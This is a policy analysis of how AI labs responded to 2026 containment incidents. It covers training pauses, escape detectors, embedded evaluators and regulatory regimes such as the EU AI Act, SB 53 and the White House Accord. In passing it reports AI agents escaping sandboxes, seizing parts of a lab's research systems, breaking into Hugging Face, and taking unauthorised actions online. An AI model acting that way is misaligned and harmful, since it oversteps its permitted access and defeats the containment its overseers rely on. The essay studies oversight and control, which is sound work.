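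After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a detector that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them or a better detector was ready.

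### Whether rivals gained ground

A pause tests the claim better if rivals keep working during it. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing parts of their research, so neither gave the other a month to get ahead. They acted after separate incidents, and nothing published suggests they agreed to pause together.

The lost time also looks small next to the lead that the best closed American models have over open-weight ones. Mozilla estimated that lead at four months, and an 11-day pause would use up about a tenth of it. The gaps between the leading American labs may be much smaller. OpenAI still finished Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own cyber tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave figures for lost customers in its account of the pauses.

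The model in the earlier example earns $1 billion a month. If 11 days without training delayed its release by 11 days, the lab would lose about $360 million with a rival whose release date was fixed, or about $33 million with no rival. The real loss was probably smaller, because engineers could do other work during the pause.

These cases show that a lab in a race sometimes accepts delay for safety. They leave open whether a lab would accept the years of disruption that SL5 could bring. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than deciding in advance how long that should take. Axios doubted that market pressure would allow enough time.

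### Why the labs accepted the costs

Fear of losing its own assets explains Anthropic's April effort well. Anthropic believed that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. OpenAI had a similar reason to act in July, because agents had taken control of parts of its own research systems. It would have wanted to stop that even if it had been indifferent to Hugging Face.

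Public exposure probably added to the pressure. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI stopped the tests, and journalists would have treated a quick return to normal work as reckless. Anthropic found its own three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the September pause. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on the day of the escape, before the public knew about it. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny by then.

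Labs may also have accepted these safeguards because they expected new laws. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, US lawmakers were discussing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. In September it called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, the newsletter AI Central reports. A company that expects regulation has good reason to show that it can control itself. This motive explains the public announcements better than it explains Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training.

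Conviction is the hardest motive to establish. The clearest case would be a lab that adopted a costly safeguard in private, with no public pressure and no benefit to its product. None of these cases fully meets that standard. Anthropic's February and April decisions come closest, but the evidence is the company's own account, published after its failures had become public. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave preparing for similar developments elsewhere as a broader reason for his company's changes.

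A government tester's experience also suggests that competition is not the only cause of weak containment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. However, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the failure was in supervision, not an accidentally open sandbox. One case also cannot show how often government testers have such problems.

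### When one lab copies another

Some safeguards spread between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's new monitors and Anthropic's escape detector as similar tools, and both labs also cut outgoing internet traffic. They may have been learning from the same failures rather than competing over safety, but a rival's example made it harder to argue that these measures were impractical.

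Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of copying, because Altman explicitly promised to match Anthropic's commitment. The evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab and can study its training, internal tests and safety decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The argument fits the facts, although Apollo wanted the work and OpenAI later hired it.

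Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give enough detail to compare two of the arrangements.

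| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them | Apollo publishes two reports |
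| What the lab can ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

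Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said it was carrying out its commitments under the White House Accord, a weaker promise it signed later in September. Copying Anthropic therefore raised OpenAI's standard, but not to Anthropic's level. The first phase may still lead to wider access.

Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators also vary. Only METR has the highest of three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need permission to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against evaluators having other significant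 business with the labs they evaluate. An evaluator that fears losing a larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

A small team of evaluators costs very little compared with training a model. The greater burden is that outsiders may see commercial secrets or publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they may reveal little about how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

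### Whether rules can make rivals pay the same

A common rule protects a careful lab only if somebody makes the others follow it. The seven US security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, including ones for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, show what that takes. In each case, a government agency or industry body had concluded that the market alone would not produce enough protection. The researchers found four elements that successful regimes need:

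- **Leadership and capacity.** Somebody has the authority, money and expertise to run the system.
- **Security requirements.** Companies know what they must protect and how well.
- **Verification.** Audits, inspections or reports show whether they have done it.
- **Enforcement.** A company that fails to comply faces a penalty or loses a benefit.

When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained. The table lists the researchers' four options for AI, with their ratings.

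| Option | Who has to comply | How somebody checks | What failure can bring | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and simulated government attacks | Rising penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Scans and outside audits | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
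| Industry certification | Companies that join | Scans, outside audits and review by an industry committee | Loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | No compliance checks | Nothing | Low | Light |

Only government standards would bind a lab that preferred to stay out, but they would need an act of Congress and, in RAND's design, a new institute within the Department of Commerce. The government could introduce the federal-use option through its purchasing rules, but a lab with enough private customers could ignore it. Industry certification would draw on the labs' technical knowledge, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But an industry body that needs members has a reason to keep its standards low.

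### What existing rules require

Several governments have adopted parts of this approach. The European and American rules below apply only to developers of the most advanced models, though the rules define that group differently.

| Rule | Duty on security | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
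| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | The state attorney general can sue; the emergency services office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
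| White House Accord | Internal controls, including against models that hack other systems | An internal team, an auditor the company chooses, and a board committee | No legal penalty |

Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which would make it harder for a lab to be the sole judge of its own compliance. California signed two more bills in September 2026 that AI Central describes as the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

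SB 53 lets each company largely write its own security standard, so it does not equalize security costs across labs. Because a lab can break the law by falling short of its promises, promising less lowers its legal risk. The law still discourages false claims about security, and published frameworks let outsiders compare labs' promises. The EU's duty to provide "adequate" security is more uniform and applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But "adequate" could mean SL2 to one engineer and SL4 to another, so the duty's effect depends heavily on how the Commission interprets the word.

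The size of the penalty also matters. The access rule discussed earlier cost a lab $40 million, mostly in delay, and reduced its expected loss by $30 million, leaving a shortfall of $10 million. A $1 million fine for omitting the rule would not persuade the lab to adopt it, even if inspectors were certain to notice. For a lab with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so a chance of about 1.7 per cent of paying it would cover the shortfall. Bad publicity and lawsuits could make even a small fine more effective than this comparison suggests.

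Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising the companies and sets no technical standards for the auditors. Of the elements in RAND's study, the Accord therefore has some requirements and verification, but no outside authority or enforcement. It is also more explicit about containment than about the theft of weights. Gan objects that auditing safety leaves each lab free to speed up.

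The signatories later agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they would form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have a board committee meet by then. Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't help much against one that hires a lenient auditor.

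The government has left room for tighter rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October. A lab that expects this report to lead to binding law might invest in security early, while one that takes the president's talk of "self-policing" at face value might not.

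### The burden on small firms

AI Central argues that audits and embedded evaluators favour large labs, which already employ lawyers and compliance staff. If an audit cost $5 million, for example, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

The newsletter also claims that open-weight developers could not host evaluators because they have no central organisation. That may be true of some volunteer projects, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek are companies with staff and computers an evaluator could visit. Its stronger complaint is that the main proposals cover audits, reports and management duties but include little about how to build a sandbox or run a dangerous test safely.

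Anthropic's conditions for outside testers show what a more specific rule could contain. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to verifying before every evaluation that the sandbox has no route to the internet, confirming that the task is solvable, stating clearly which systems are out of bounds, and monitoring the model as it works. A contractor that adopts these practices for Anthropic could use them for other labs at little extra cost, so the standard might spread without a law.

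Mitch and colleagues address the concern about small firms through proportionality, matching a company's duties to its risk and its ability to meet them. California partly does this by reserving its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company that size, the same $5 million audit would cost at most 1 per cent of revenue.

A small company exempt from the rules because of its low revenue may still hold a dangerous model. The EU instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. This covers small developers with powerful models, but they may struggle to afford the duties it gives them. Governments could reduce that burden by sharing the fixed costs. RAND suggests wider access to government security testing and staff vetting, which would help a start-up more than a lab that already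 has its own teams.
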